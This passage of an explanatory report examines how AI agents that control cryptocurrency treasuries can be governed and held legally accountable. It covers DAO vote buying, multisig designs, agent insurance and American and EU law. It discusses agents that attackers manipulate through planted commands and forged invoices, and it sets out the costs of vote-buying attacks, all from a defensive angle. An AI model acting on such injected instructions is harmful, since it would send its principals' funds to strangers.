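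A few large token holders decide most votes. Pahari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as few as three voters, on average, controlled the majority of votes cast at Compound, a lending service. According to *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025), Feichtinger and colleagues found that in 17 of 21 governance systems, fewer than ten participants had control. Project insiders are often among the large holders. A study cited in *Slaying the Dragon* found that in 7.54% of 872 DAOs, the contributors had enough votes, on average, to decide the outcome alone. If an operator kept most of an agent's tokens, a vote would not protect the other holders from the operator.

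#### The price of a majority

Low turnout can make a treasury cheap to steal. Suppose the invented agent's tokens are worth $5,000,000 and a simple majority of votes cast can send the $1,000,000 treasury anywhere. If holders of 5% of the tokens vote, all against the theft, an attacker needs slightly more than $250,000 worth of tokens to outvote them. Even if those tokens then became worthless, the attacker would gain almost $750,000, less any extra paid because the buying raised the price. A minimum turnout of 20% would mean the attacker needed about $750,000 worth of tokens, but it would also block honest proposals whenever too few holders voted.

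Some DAOs limit the power of large holders through quadratic voting, in which a holder's votes equal the square root of their tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes. But if they split the tokens among 10,000 addresses, each address gets one vote, for a total of 10,000. Quadratic voting therefore needs a reliable way to tell people apart, which blockchains don't provide.

An attacker may not have to buy tokens. A 2024 survey of attacks on DAOs defines bribery as paying for votes or voting power without acquiring the tokens. Bribing a few delegates may be enough. Delegates can vote with other people's tokens, so they don't bear the loss if the price collapses after an attack. Most delegates are publicly known, at least by a pseudonym, which is some deterrent.

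*DAO Decentralization* (2023) describes a "Dark DAO", a secret scheme that pays token holders according to how many tokens they vote with. Restrictions on participants' keys ensure that they vote as directed. Participants could also bet on a fall in the token's price and then vote for a harmful proposal. The evidence for vote buying is weaker than for low turnout, since these papers mainly show that vote buying is possible. *SoK* calls it a plausible future concern, although contracts that help people buy votes already exist.

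#### Security councils

Many DAOs also have a security council, a multisig whose members can act in an emergency or overturn a vote. The council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, used its emergency power in April 2026 after a theft of at least $293 million from the service Kelp. Nine of its 12 members voted to move 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from an address linked to the theft into a frozen wallet, according to Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026). The council did not need the thief's key, but if nine votes were the minimum, any four members could have blocked the transfer by refusing or being unreachable.

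The earlier statement that nobody can freeze ether holds on Ethereum itself, but a treasury on a network like Arbitrum also depends on whoever can change that network's contracts. Some users complained that a network whose council could do this was not decentralised. The council responded by leaving the next decision to token holders. *Arbitrum Freezes $71M in ETH Linked to Kelp DAO Exploit* (Frances, 2026) reports that the ether could move again only after they voted.

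The same split between council and voters slowed a recovery later that year. The council froze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's token, on 29 October, the day of the Binance theft. On 5 November, Binance asked for them back. By 2 December, holders had cast 160.6 million ARB in favour, just above the required 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close on 4 December, followed by a delay of at least 18 days. Even if the vote passed and no court objected, the funds would have stayed frozen for at least 54 days. Binance could wait that long, but an agent that needed the frozen funds to pay its server bill would have shut down.

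#### What a vote cannot reach

When a voting contract controls the treasury contract, the operator can't overrule a vote. Each proposal contains the exact transaction, such as a $20,000 payment to an auditor, and the treasury executes it if the vote passes. Allen and colleagues warn that many DAOs don't work this way. Their token holders vote on a website, and trusted signers then carry out the decision from a multisig, so the signers could ignore the vote.

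Whoever can log in to an agent's server controls it. If token holders vote to remove an instruction from the agent's prompt, no smart contract can edit the file, so the operator can refuse. Allen and colleagues make the same point about training AI models. A vote can directly change code on a blockchain, but "for off-chain AI models, this link is broken". They suggest that developers could deposit money and lose it unless they prove they trained a model as the vote required. Such proofs are still far from practical for the most advanced models.

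Holders who control the treasury can still pressure the operator by revoking the agent's session key or refusing to pay for the server. They can enforce a vote on the agent's software more directly if the agent is sealed in a TEE and the DAO has to approve its code.

### Bonds and insurance

A bond is money that somebody deposits in advance and loses if they break a promise. In the earlier illustration, a selfish operator who expected no punishment gained $500,000 by taking the treasury. A bond of more than $500,000 would remove that gain, as long as it earned the operator the usual 10% a year while locked. Few people who run an agent alone could afford this, and somebody would still have to decide whether a theft had happened.

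In October 2026, Hua and colleagues proposed a more modest scheme called verifiable agent insurance. The company that provides an agent registers promises in a contract as rules that a program can check, such as that the agent will pay only approved merchants and stay under a cap on each payment. The company also deposits a reserve to pay successful claims. In another example, a reserve of 1 ether covers ten claims of 0.1 ether each.

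The evidence comes from the software that connects the model to its tools. It records every request, its result and any approval by the user. After each record, the software sends the user a signed fingerprint of the history so far, so the company can't rewrite that history without detection. A user who finds a violation files a claim and puts down a deposit. The company then has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier, who compares it with the fingerprints and runs the rule on it. The user gets paid if the agent broke the rule or if the record is missing or altered. Otherwise, the company receives the user's deposit.

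Hua and colleagues tested the scheme on three sets of standard tasks. It detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained any, and raised a false alarm in 6.7% of the 298 that didn't. When the agents' software also recorded permissions in a structured form, detection rose to 79.8% and false alarms to 7.4%. Detection exceeded 90% in tests where attackers planted commands in text the agent read, but the researchers could write rules for those known attacks, including one against a specific phishing link. On the other two sets of tasks combined, the scheme caught only 18% of faulty runs, or 59% with structured permission records. These lower figures are a better guide to how well it would catch mistakes that nobody has predicted.

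The scheme leaves a lot uncovered:

- harm that requires judgement, such as a defamatory post
- the effects of general computer commands, since the record shows the command but not everything it did
- anything the agent does outside the recorded software
- losses greater than the fixed payment
- claims that arrive after the company has drained its reserve by staging violations in its own sessions

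For an agent with a treasury, the largest gap involves the operator. Someone who takes $1,000,000 with the owner's key bypasses the agent, so the record contains no violation. Token holders couldn't claim either, because only a registered user of the agent can. Hua and colleagues correctly argue that a payment rule could have identified Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 mistake, but Pash both ran the agent and supplied its money, so he would have been insuring himself.

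*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a bond that pays for damage only after an attempt at repair. If an agent deletes too much of a customer's database, for example, the operator restores a saved copy, and the bond pays for the remaining damage up to an agreed limit. Evidence signed by the database company can lead to a quick settlement, while evidence signed only by the operator's software goes to an arbitrator. The design excludes irreversible transfers, so it would not cover a stolen treasury, but it could compensate outsiders whom the agent harmed in other ways.

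Quick settlement also depends on somebody checking the claims. A challenger wins the claimant's deposit by proving the claim false and loses their own deposit otherwise. If both deposits are $1,000 and checking costs $50, a challenge is worthwhile only when the claim is more than 52.5% likely to be false. With $100 deposits, the threshold rises to 75%, so small false claims will often go unchallenged.

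In tests with artificial database failures, the bond cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permissions and repairs alone. An ordinary company that held the deposit and applied the same rule did equally well. The contract's advantage is that an operator can't refuse to pay, which matters only if the parties have no company they all trust.

### A combined design

The operator of the invented agent could put the $1,000,000 treasury in a smart account with these rules:

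- **Allowance:** The agent's session key can spend $500 per calendar day with five approved data sellers. It expires after 90 days unless two signers renew it.
- **Signatures:** Any other payment needs two of three signatures. The signers are the operator, a deputy who knows how to run the agent, and an accountant with no other tie to the project.
- **Delay:** Two signers can tighten a rule at once. Loosening a rule, replacing a signer or changing the code also needs two signatures but takes effect 14 days later.
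- **Pause:** A fourth person holds a pause-only key like the one described earlier, which can suspend all payments for seven days at a time, with 30 days between pauses.

Token holders get no vote over the treasury, because when turnout is low, someone could buy a controlling share of the votes for less than the treasury holds. The table compares this design with a smart account that has a $5,000 daily cap and a single owner's key.

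| Test | Greatest loss with one owner's key | Greatest loss with the combined design |
|---|---|---|
| The operator dies | $1,000,000, if nobody has a backup | $45,500, if nobody acts before the session key expires |
| The operator is dishonest | $1,000,000 at once | $500 a day |
| Two signers collude | Does not apply | $1,000,000 at once |
| A stranger misleads the agent for three days | $20,000 | $2,000 |

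#### A dead operator

The deputy and the accountant can still make payments, and after 14 days they can replace the operator. They should do so promptly, because until then they have a two-of-two wallet, and losing either key would mean losing the whole treasury. The chance of that is about 0.4% over 14 days and 9.75% over a year. An inactivity transfer, triggered when no two signers have acted together for a year, could recover the money if a second key were lost.

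The design does not cover the server, the model account or the agent's social media. If the operator left no succession plan, the treasury could remain intact while the agent disappeared.

#### A dishonest operator

The operator can't take the treasury alone but still runs the server and can use the session key. If the operator secretly owns one of the approved data sellers, sham purchases could bring in $182,500 a year. Over five years, the project's average life in the earlier model, that would total $912,500, almost as much as stealing the treasury. The payments would be visible on the ledger but would look like ordinary purchases. The accountant should therefore check who owns each seller and whether the agent uses the data, especially before renewing the key.

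An operator who keeps two of the three keys, or appoints a relative as the deputy, defeats the purpose of shared control from the start. Any operator can also refuse to run the agent unless the others approve a pay rise. The others can withhold the money and start a copy from a backup, but they can't make the operator hand over the original agent's social media account.

#### Colluding signers

The delay applies only to rule changes, so it doesn't hold up a $1,000,000 payment with two signatures. Two dishonest signers could empty the treasury before the fourth person noticed.

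Applying the same 14-day delay to any payment that takes the week's total above $20,000 would fix this. The fourth person could pause the process for up to seven more days, giving others up to three weeks to go to court. Somebody also needs the power to cancel. If the fourth person could cancel alone, they could block every change, including their own removal. Requiring the fourth person and the remaining signer to cancel together makes that abuse harder.

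The delay would also slow honest signers trying to rescue the money. If they discovered a flaw in the account's code, a thief might find it too within the 14 days. They can prepare by setting up a second account with the same signers, limits and delays but different code, and having the first account allow immediate transfers of any size to that one address. Honest signers could then move the money away from the flawed code without waiting, and colluding signers would gain nothing by moving it there. The second account wouldn't help if someone had stolen two of the keys.

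#### A faulty agent

A stranger who misleads the agent can make it spend only $500 a day, and only with approved sellers. The bigger danger is a request the agent sends to the signers. Suppose it has read a forged invoice and asks for $15,000 to pay a new supplier, with a convincing explanation. If the deputy and the accountant both rely on that explanation, the second signature adds no protection. At least one of them should call the supplier, using a number the agent didn't provide, and check the address in the transaction itself.

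A pause stops the payments but not the agent, so the deputy needs a server login that works when the operator is asleep. The limits also delay everyday purchases. An agent that needs $3,000 worth of data at three in the morning has to wait until two people wake up and approve the purchase.

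## Who owns the funds and who answers for the agent in law

The signers in that design can move the $1,000,000, but holding the keys doesn't determine who owns it. A thief who copies a private key controls the money without owning it, and an heir may own money that nobody can move. An agent can't own the funds it controls.

An owner must be a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that can own property, make contracts and go to court. American law does not treat AI systems as legal persons, and statutes in Idaho and Utah rule out legal personhood for AI. Money that an agent earns therefore belongs to someone else, usually its operator.

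Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a 2022 addition that most American states have adopted, deals with control of digital assets. A person has control if they can enjoy an asset's benefits, exclude others from it and transfer it. Control doesn't make a thief the owner, but a buyer who gets control, pays for the asset, acts honestly and has no notice of another claim can keep it, even if the seller stole it. If a thief sold the treasury's ether to such a buyer, the original owner could sue only the thief.

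### Who can own the treasury

The choice of owner matters most when the person in charge dies, steals or runs out of money. The table gives typical rules, which vary by jurisdiction.

| Legal owner | Who owes duties, and to whom | Who can replace the person in charge | If that person dies | If the owner can't pay its debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named individual | No duty to token holders without a contract or trust | Nobody | The heirs inherit the treasury | Personal creditors can take it |
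| Company | Directors or managers, to the company and its owners | The owners | The company continues | The company's creditors come before its owners |
| Trust | Trustee, to the beneficiaries | A court, or whoever the trust document names | A successor trustee takes over | The trustee's personal creditors can't reach it |
| Foundation | Directors, to the foundation | Whoever its constitution names | The foundation continues | The foundation's creditors come first |
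| DAO entity | Depends on the statute and the DAO's own rules | Usually the members, by vote | The entity continues | The entity's creditors come first, and members usually owe nothing |

Suppose the operator personally owns the $1,000,000 treasury, has $200,000 in other assets and owes $2,000,000 from a failed restaurant. The creditors can claim all $1,200,000 and recover 60% of the debt, leaving nothing for the agent. If a company owned the treasury, the restaurant's creditors could pursue the operator's stake in the company but usually not the treasury. If the operator held the treasury only as trustee for other people, those creditors would have no claim to it, unless the operator had set up the trust to cheat them.

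A company protects token holders less than its name may suggest. Its managers owe duties to the company and its owners, and buying a token on the market does not make someone an owner. An operator who is the sole owner can legally pay themselves the whole treasury, as long as the company can still pay its debts.

A trust gives the strongest rights against a dishonest manager, because beneficiaries can ask a court to remove the trustee and recover the money. The agent can't be a beneficiary because it is not a legal person, but many American states allow trusts for a purpose, such as keeping an agent running. They often limit these trusts to 21 years and require a person to enforce the terms. A promise to set up a trust later, like Ayrey's in October 2024, usually does not create one.

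Many cryptocurrency projects use foundations in the Cayman Islands. A foundation company there can exist without members as long as it has a supervisor to watch the directors. Its beneficiaries have no right to sue unless its constitution gives them one, so token holders need to check the constitution to know whether they can sue.

Wyoming lets DAOs organise as decentralised unincorporated nonprofit associations, which must have at least 100 members. Such an association can own a treasury in its own name, and its members aren't liable for its debts merely because they are members. It can pay people for their work but can't distribute profits as dividends.

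None of these legal forms changes who holds the private key. A court can order an operator to hand over the key and jail them for refusing, but it can't sign a transaction without the key.

### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that software could get most of the benefits of legal personhood without any new law. He set out the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and developed it in later work. An LLC, or limited liability company, is an American company whose owners are called members. Bayern's method has four steps:

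1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs it, which commits it to act as the software decides.
3. The person transfers money or other property to the LLC.
4. The person resigns, leaving an LLC with no members and software in charge.

The software would still not be a legal person, but the LLC is one and so could own the treasury and sign contracts on the software's instructions.

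The fourth step is the legally difficult one because, under the model LLC statute that many states have copied, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that an operating agreement could let the company continue, since this rule isn't on the statute's list of rules an agreement can't change. If a court disagreed, two LLCs could each become the other's only member, so both would have a member but no human would own either.

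Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, rejects this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019). He argues that legislators wrote these statutes for businesses that people own, and that courts would not use a gap in the text to create something so different. Lynn LoPucki accepts in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the method could work but considers it dangerous, because criminals could use such companies and punishment would not deter a company with no people behind it. LoPucki also doubts that states would close the gap, because they compete for company fees.

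Scherer's reading seems more likely to win in court, since judges usually avoid interpretations that the legislature plainly didn't intend. The proposal rests on statutes, and no American court is known to have approved a company of this kind.

A company with no members may also struggle to recover stolen funds. Suppose the hypothetical operator forms such a company, resigns and secretly keeps a copy of the private key. Taking the $1,000,000 would be theft from the company. But the company can sue only if somebody acts for it, and it acts through software on the operator's server. Prosecutors could still step in, though there would be no member or shareholder with a reason to notice the loss and complain. Removing the last member stops that member from taking the money lawfully, but it also removes the person most likely to recover it after a theft.

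### When an agent makes a contract or a mistake

Two American laws cover contracts that software makes: the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. Both use the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. A contract can be valid even if no human knew about it, but under the federal act, the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it would bind.

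If the hypothetical agent orders $5,000 worth of data from an approved seller, it is settled that the operator owes the money, even though a machine placed the order. The official commentary on the state act, written in 1999, describes such a program as a tool of the person who uses it. It leaves courts to adapt that definition if programs become able to act autonomously.

The law is less clear when a stranger has tricked the agent into placing an order. The operator can argue that the order was the stranger's act. The seller can reply that the operator put the agent in charge and gave every sign that its orders were genuine. A company must often honour a deal made by an employee if the company's own conduct led the other side to believe that the employee had authority. The seller can invoke this rule only by analogy, because American agency law does not recognise a computer program as an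 agent.

The state act also lets a person cancel some transactions if they make a mistake while dealing with somebody else's program, such as mistyping an order, and the program gives them no chance to correct it. This rule would not have helped Pash, whose own agent, Lobstar Wilde, gave away tokens. He might have asked a court to make the recipient return the tokens as a mistaken gift, but he had told the agent to spend as it liked, so a judge would have had to decide whose mistake counted.

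A Singapore case gives the best indication of how a court might treat an AI agent's trades. In 2017, a fault on the exchange Quoine led trading programs to exchange ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the company that had profited, sued. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2. It looked at what the programmer had known and intended when writing the code, since the program only followed fixed rules. That test is hard to apply to a language model, whose operator can't predict each output.

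### Who pays for a harmful transfer

Suppose an operator runs an agent for a client, and a stranger tricks the agent into sending away $20,000 of the client's money. The stranger is liable for fraud but has disappeared. The client could consider suing four other parties.

| Defendant | What the client would argue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Broke the contract or failed to take reasonable care | The contract may limit liability, or the operator may have no money |
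| Developer of the model or software | Supplied a defective product | Many states restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial |
| Wallet company | Failed to apply a spending limit it had promised | Its terms may exclude the loss, and the limit may have worked as written |
| Signers | Approved the transfer without checking it | They may have owed the client no duty, or had no reason for suspicion |

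The operator is most likely to be liable, because they chose the agent's permissions and took on the client. A developer who only published free software is less directly connected to the loss. A wallet company's liability depends on what it promised, so the client would have a much better claim against it if the company had accidentally removed a recipient list than if the client had never set one.

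Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that they were careful or that something else caused the loss.

Signers who help protect a treasury therefore accept some legal risk. The accountant in the combined design might have to explain to a court why they approved a forged invoice. A written agreement should state what each signer must check, to whom they owe that duty and who pays if they get it wrong.

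### Ooki DAO and the people who vote

A group that shares control without forming a legal entity faces a larger risk. The leading American example is *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, brought by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets. The company bZeroX ran a leveraged cryptocurrency trading service. In 2021 it transferred control to a DAO, and one founder told the community that the founders would be unable to do anything when regulators asked them to comply.

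In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO. It delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. A federal judge in California accepted this method of delivery and ruled that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association. Nobody came to court to defend the DAO. In June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment, imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the DAO to stop trading and close its website.

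The case shows that a regulator can win a judgment against a DAO with no legal entity, but it doesn't establish that each voter must pay. In its settlement with the founders, the CFTC argued that token holders who vote become members and share the group's debts. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because the commodities statute doesn't make people liable for voting. The default judgment was against the DAO alone, and the judge heard no defence on the merits.

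Customers of the same service sued after thieves tricked a developer into revealing private keys and stole about $55 million. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), another California judge let 19 customers proceed with a claim that the DAO was a general partnership and that holders of its governance token were partners. Each partner in a general partnership can be personally liable for the group's whole debt. If ten partners lose a $1,000,000 case and nine have no money, the tenth may have to pay it all. The ruling didn't decide whether the customers were right.

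Voting on how an agent spends its treasury can give token holders power over its operator, but without a legal entity it may also expose them to the agent's debts. Those voters look more like partners than a GOAT holder who has no vote over Truth Terminal does, especially if they hope to share the agent's profits. Wyoming's legal form for DAOs exists largely to protect token holders from this liability.

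### When running a wallet becomes money transmission

A money transmitter accepts money, or a substitute for it, from one person and sends it to another person or place. American law requires money transmitters to register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and to take steps against money laundering. Many states also require a licence.

FinCEN first applied this definition to virtual currency in guidance from 2013. Its main distinction, as Allen and colleagues summarise it, is that ordinary holders and miners who spend what they mined are users, while exchangers and administrators of a currency are money transmitters. An operator whose agent buys data with the operator's own funds seems to be a user.

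FinCEN's 2019 guidance classifies wallet companies by who owns the money, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the blockchain, and whether the company has total independent control of the money. A company that holds customers' funds and can move them on its own is a money transmitter, but one that supplies software for customers to hold their own keys is not. A company that only adds a second signature to a multisig wallet is also exempt if the customer has to sign too.

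These rules suit some of the arrangements described earlier better than others:

- A wallet company that holds the whole key for its customers is on the regulated side.
- A company that holds one of two MPC shares, while the customer holds the other, resembles the multisig company. The guidance discusses separate keys, so extending it to shares of one key is an argument by analogy.
- A trading service like LootBot, which could take its fee directly from customers' wallets, had much more control than a software supplier.
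- The developer of a sealed agent may control no key at all, yet still run the service and collect fees.

FinCEN's guidance also covers decentralised applications, which are programs that run on a blockchain. If such a program accepts and transmits value, FinCEN may treat its owner or operator as a money transmitter. The guidance interprets the regulations but doesn't bind courts. The prosecution of a Tornado Cash developer raised the question of how much control matters.

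### The Tornado Cash cases

Users of the mixing service Tornado Cash withdrew their money to new addresses with a mathematical proof that didn't reveal which deposit was theirs. The developers couldn't take the deposits, and in 2020 they had given up the power to change the main contracts in a procedure with more than 1,000 volunteers. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, US authorities say criminals laundered more than $7 billion through the service from 2019, much of it for a North Korean hacking group.

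#### Van Loon v. Treasury

Six users of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixing service, challenged the Treasury's 2022 sanctions on it. The statute behind the sanctions lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled that the service's unchangeable smart contracts weren't property, because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and a trial court declared them unlawful the following month.

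The government may still be able to reach an agent that nobody controls. The ruling interpreted only one statute and applied only to contracts without an owner's key. A smart account whose owner can change its rules would probably still count as property. Even if nobody could own the contract, somebody could own the $1,000,000 inside it, and an issuer could freeze any stablecoins there.

#### United States v. Storm

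The authorities arrested Roman Storm, one of the three founders, in August 2023. Two years later, a New York jury convicted him of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on two other charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions.

Before the trial, prosecutors dropped the argument that Storm should have registered with FinCEN. They relied instead on a separate part of the law, which covers sending money that a person knows comes from crime. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that every developer of such software must register. But the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, ruled in 2024 that the criminal statute doesn't require control over the funds. That ruling weakens the protection developers thought they had under FinCEN's guidance.

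In April 2026 Judge Failla heard Roman Storm's request to overturn the verdict. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, the test is whether a rational jury could have found every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. The defence argued that knowing about misuse doesn't prove criminal intent. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that the defence also argued that updating a lawful service doesn't make a developer responsible for criminals who use it. Prosecutors replied that, besides writing code, Storm had deployed and updated the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it.

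When Failla asked whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime, a prosecutor said no, but suggested that maintaining it could be. Failla did not rule that day. Prosecutors had asked to retry the two undecided charges between 5 and 12 October 2026. A ruling or a second trial could have changed the position since April, and the court's docket would show either.

The government's policy adds to the uncertainty. Crypto Valley Journal reports that a Justice Department official said after the verdict that writing code without ill intent isn't a crime, and that the department would not approve new prosecutions over truly decentralised services that only automate transfers between users. The New York prosecutors still continued their case against Storm. A Dutch court had already sentenced another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months for money laundering in May 2024.

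Under these cases, the developer of a sealed agent faces more legal risk from staying involved than from having published the code. Someone who gives up the key but keeps updating the agent, pays for its website and collects fees can no longer rescue the funds but may still be responsible for them. A developer who leaves altogether has a better defence, but then nobody will fix the agent.

### Tokens that depend on one person's work

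Dependence on a single person has its most direct legal effect in securities law. If a token sale is a sale of securities, the seller must register it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. The main test for whether a sale counts comes from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), in which a Florida company sold strips of citrus grove together with contracts to manage the trees. The Supreme Court ruled that the buyers had bought investment contracts, a kind of security, because they had invested money in a common enterprise and expected profits from other people's efforts.

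The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), which took effect on 23 March 2026, sets out how the agencies now apply this test. A token usually isn't a security in itself. It becomes subject to an investment contract if the issuer attracts buyers by promising to do the work that decides whether the project succeeds ("essential managerial efforts"), and buyers could reasonably expect to profit from that work.

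The details of the promise matter for agents run by one person. The promise must come from the issuer or someone acting for it, before or during the sale. It is likely to count if it includes milestones, a timeline, funding and named staff, but a vague promise probably isn't enough. The interpretation classifies memecoins as digital collectibles, whose price depends on supply and demand.

GOAT would probably fall into that group. An anonymous person launched it, and Ayrey's later work on Truth Terminal was not a promise from the issuer, unless the two had worked together. Buyers depended on him for the agent's posts, but that dependence doesn't create an investment contract without a relevant promise. The agencies don't discuss GOAT, so this is an inference from their view.

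Suppose instead that the operator had sold the agent's token with a plan to hire two engineers, improve the agent's trading within a year and use the profits to raise the token's price. Buyers would have a much stronger argument that they bought an investment contract. If the token also gave them a legal claim to part of the $1,000,000 treasury, the token itself might be a security, because the collectibles and commodities in the interpretation carry no claim on a business's income or assets. Holders would then be better protected than holders of a memecoin, but the operator would face more regulation.

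No settled rule covers whether an AI agent's own work counts as "the efforts of others", and the agencies don't discuss it. An operator might promise that a sealed agent would trade profitably with nobody in charge. Buyers could answer that the profits still came from the operator's work, because the operator built and sold the agent.

#### When the operator leaves

An investment contract can end either when the issuer finishes the promised work or when buyers no longer have reason to expect it. The SEC and CFTC say that buyers can lose that reason after the issuer widely publicises that it has abandoned the project, or after a long enough silence. Once the contract ends, the token can trade without the securities rules that applied before.

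An operator who walks away can therefore make future sales of the token less regulated just when holders are worst off. But buyers may still have claims over an earlier unregistered sale, and the issuer may still be liable for misleading them.

In August 2026 the SEC proposed a more formal route, in which the issuer could certify that it had completed or permanently stopped all the essential work it had promised. The token would then no longer be subject to an investment contract (Orrick, 2026). The SEC could challenge the certificate (Fintech & Digital Assets, *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings*, 2026). States would lose the power to require registration of these offerings but could still pursue fraud.

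A separate exemption for startups would be open to individual issuers, so an agent's operator might qualify without forming a company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed SEC Regulation Crypto Assets* adds that the issuer would have to certify that it intends to finish the promised work within four years, and could use the exemption only once for the same or a similar token. Public comments were due by 20 October, according to the Federal Register (2026). The rules are still proposals, so operators can't rely on them yet.

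#### The stalled CLARITY Act

Congress has not settled which tokens the SEC should regulate and which the CFTC should. The CLARITY Act would divide oversight between the two agencies. The House passed it 294 to 134 in July 2025, and the Senate Banking Committee approved it 15 to 9 in May 2026. On 15 September, a vote to open debate in the full Senate failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes needed. Crypto Valley Journal's *Clarity Act* identifies two main disputes, over ethics rules for officials who own digital assets and whether stablecoin issuers may pay rewards.

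The bill was still stalled on 1 December, when senator-elect Andy Barr urged the SEC and CFTC to use it as a blueprint for their own rules, according to MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation*. JPMorgan analysts think the bill could return in 2027 but consider agency rules less durable than a statute. A later commission could withdraw the March interpretation, and a court can already disagree with it because *Howey* is still binding.

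### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design certain AI systems so that people can oversee them. This duty does not cover every agent with a wallet. Where it applies, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, reject its output and stop it safely. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with enough training and authority.

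The duty covers only high-risk systems. These include AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, and AI for listed uses such as hiring, policing, border control and critical infrastructure. An agent that trades its operator's cryptocurrency, tips strangers or buys market data isn't high-risk merely because it can spend money. If the same agent decided which people could borrow from its treasury, it might be high-risk, because assessing a person's creditworthiness is also a listed use.

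The duty does not yet apply either. It was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed that to 2 December 2027. The same law moved the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

Even for a high-risk agent, the duty to provide a way to stop it wouldn't determine who owns the treasury or who must be able to move its funds.
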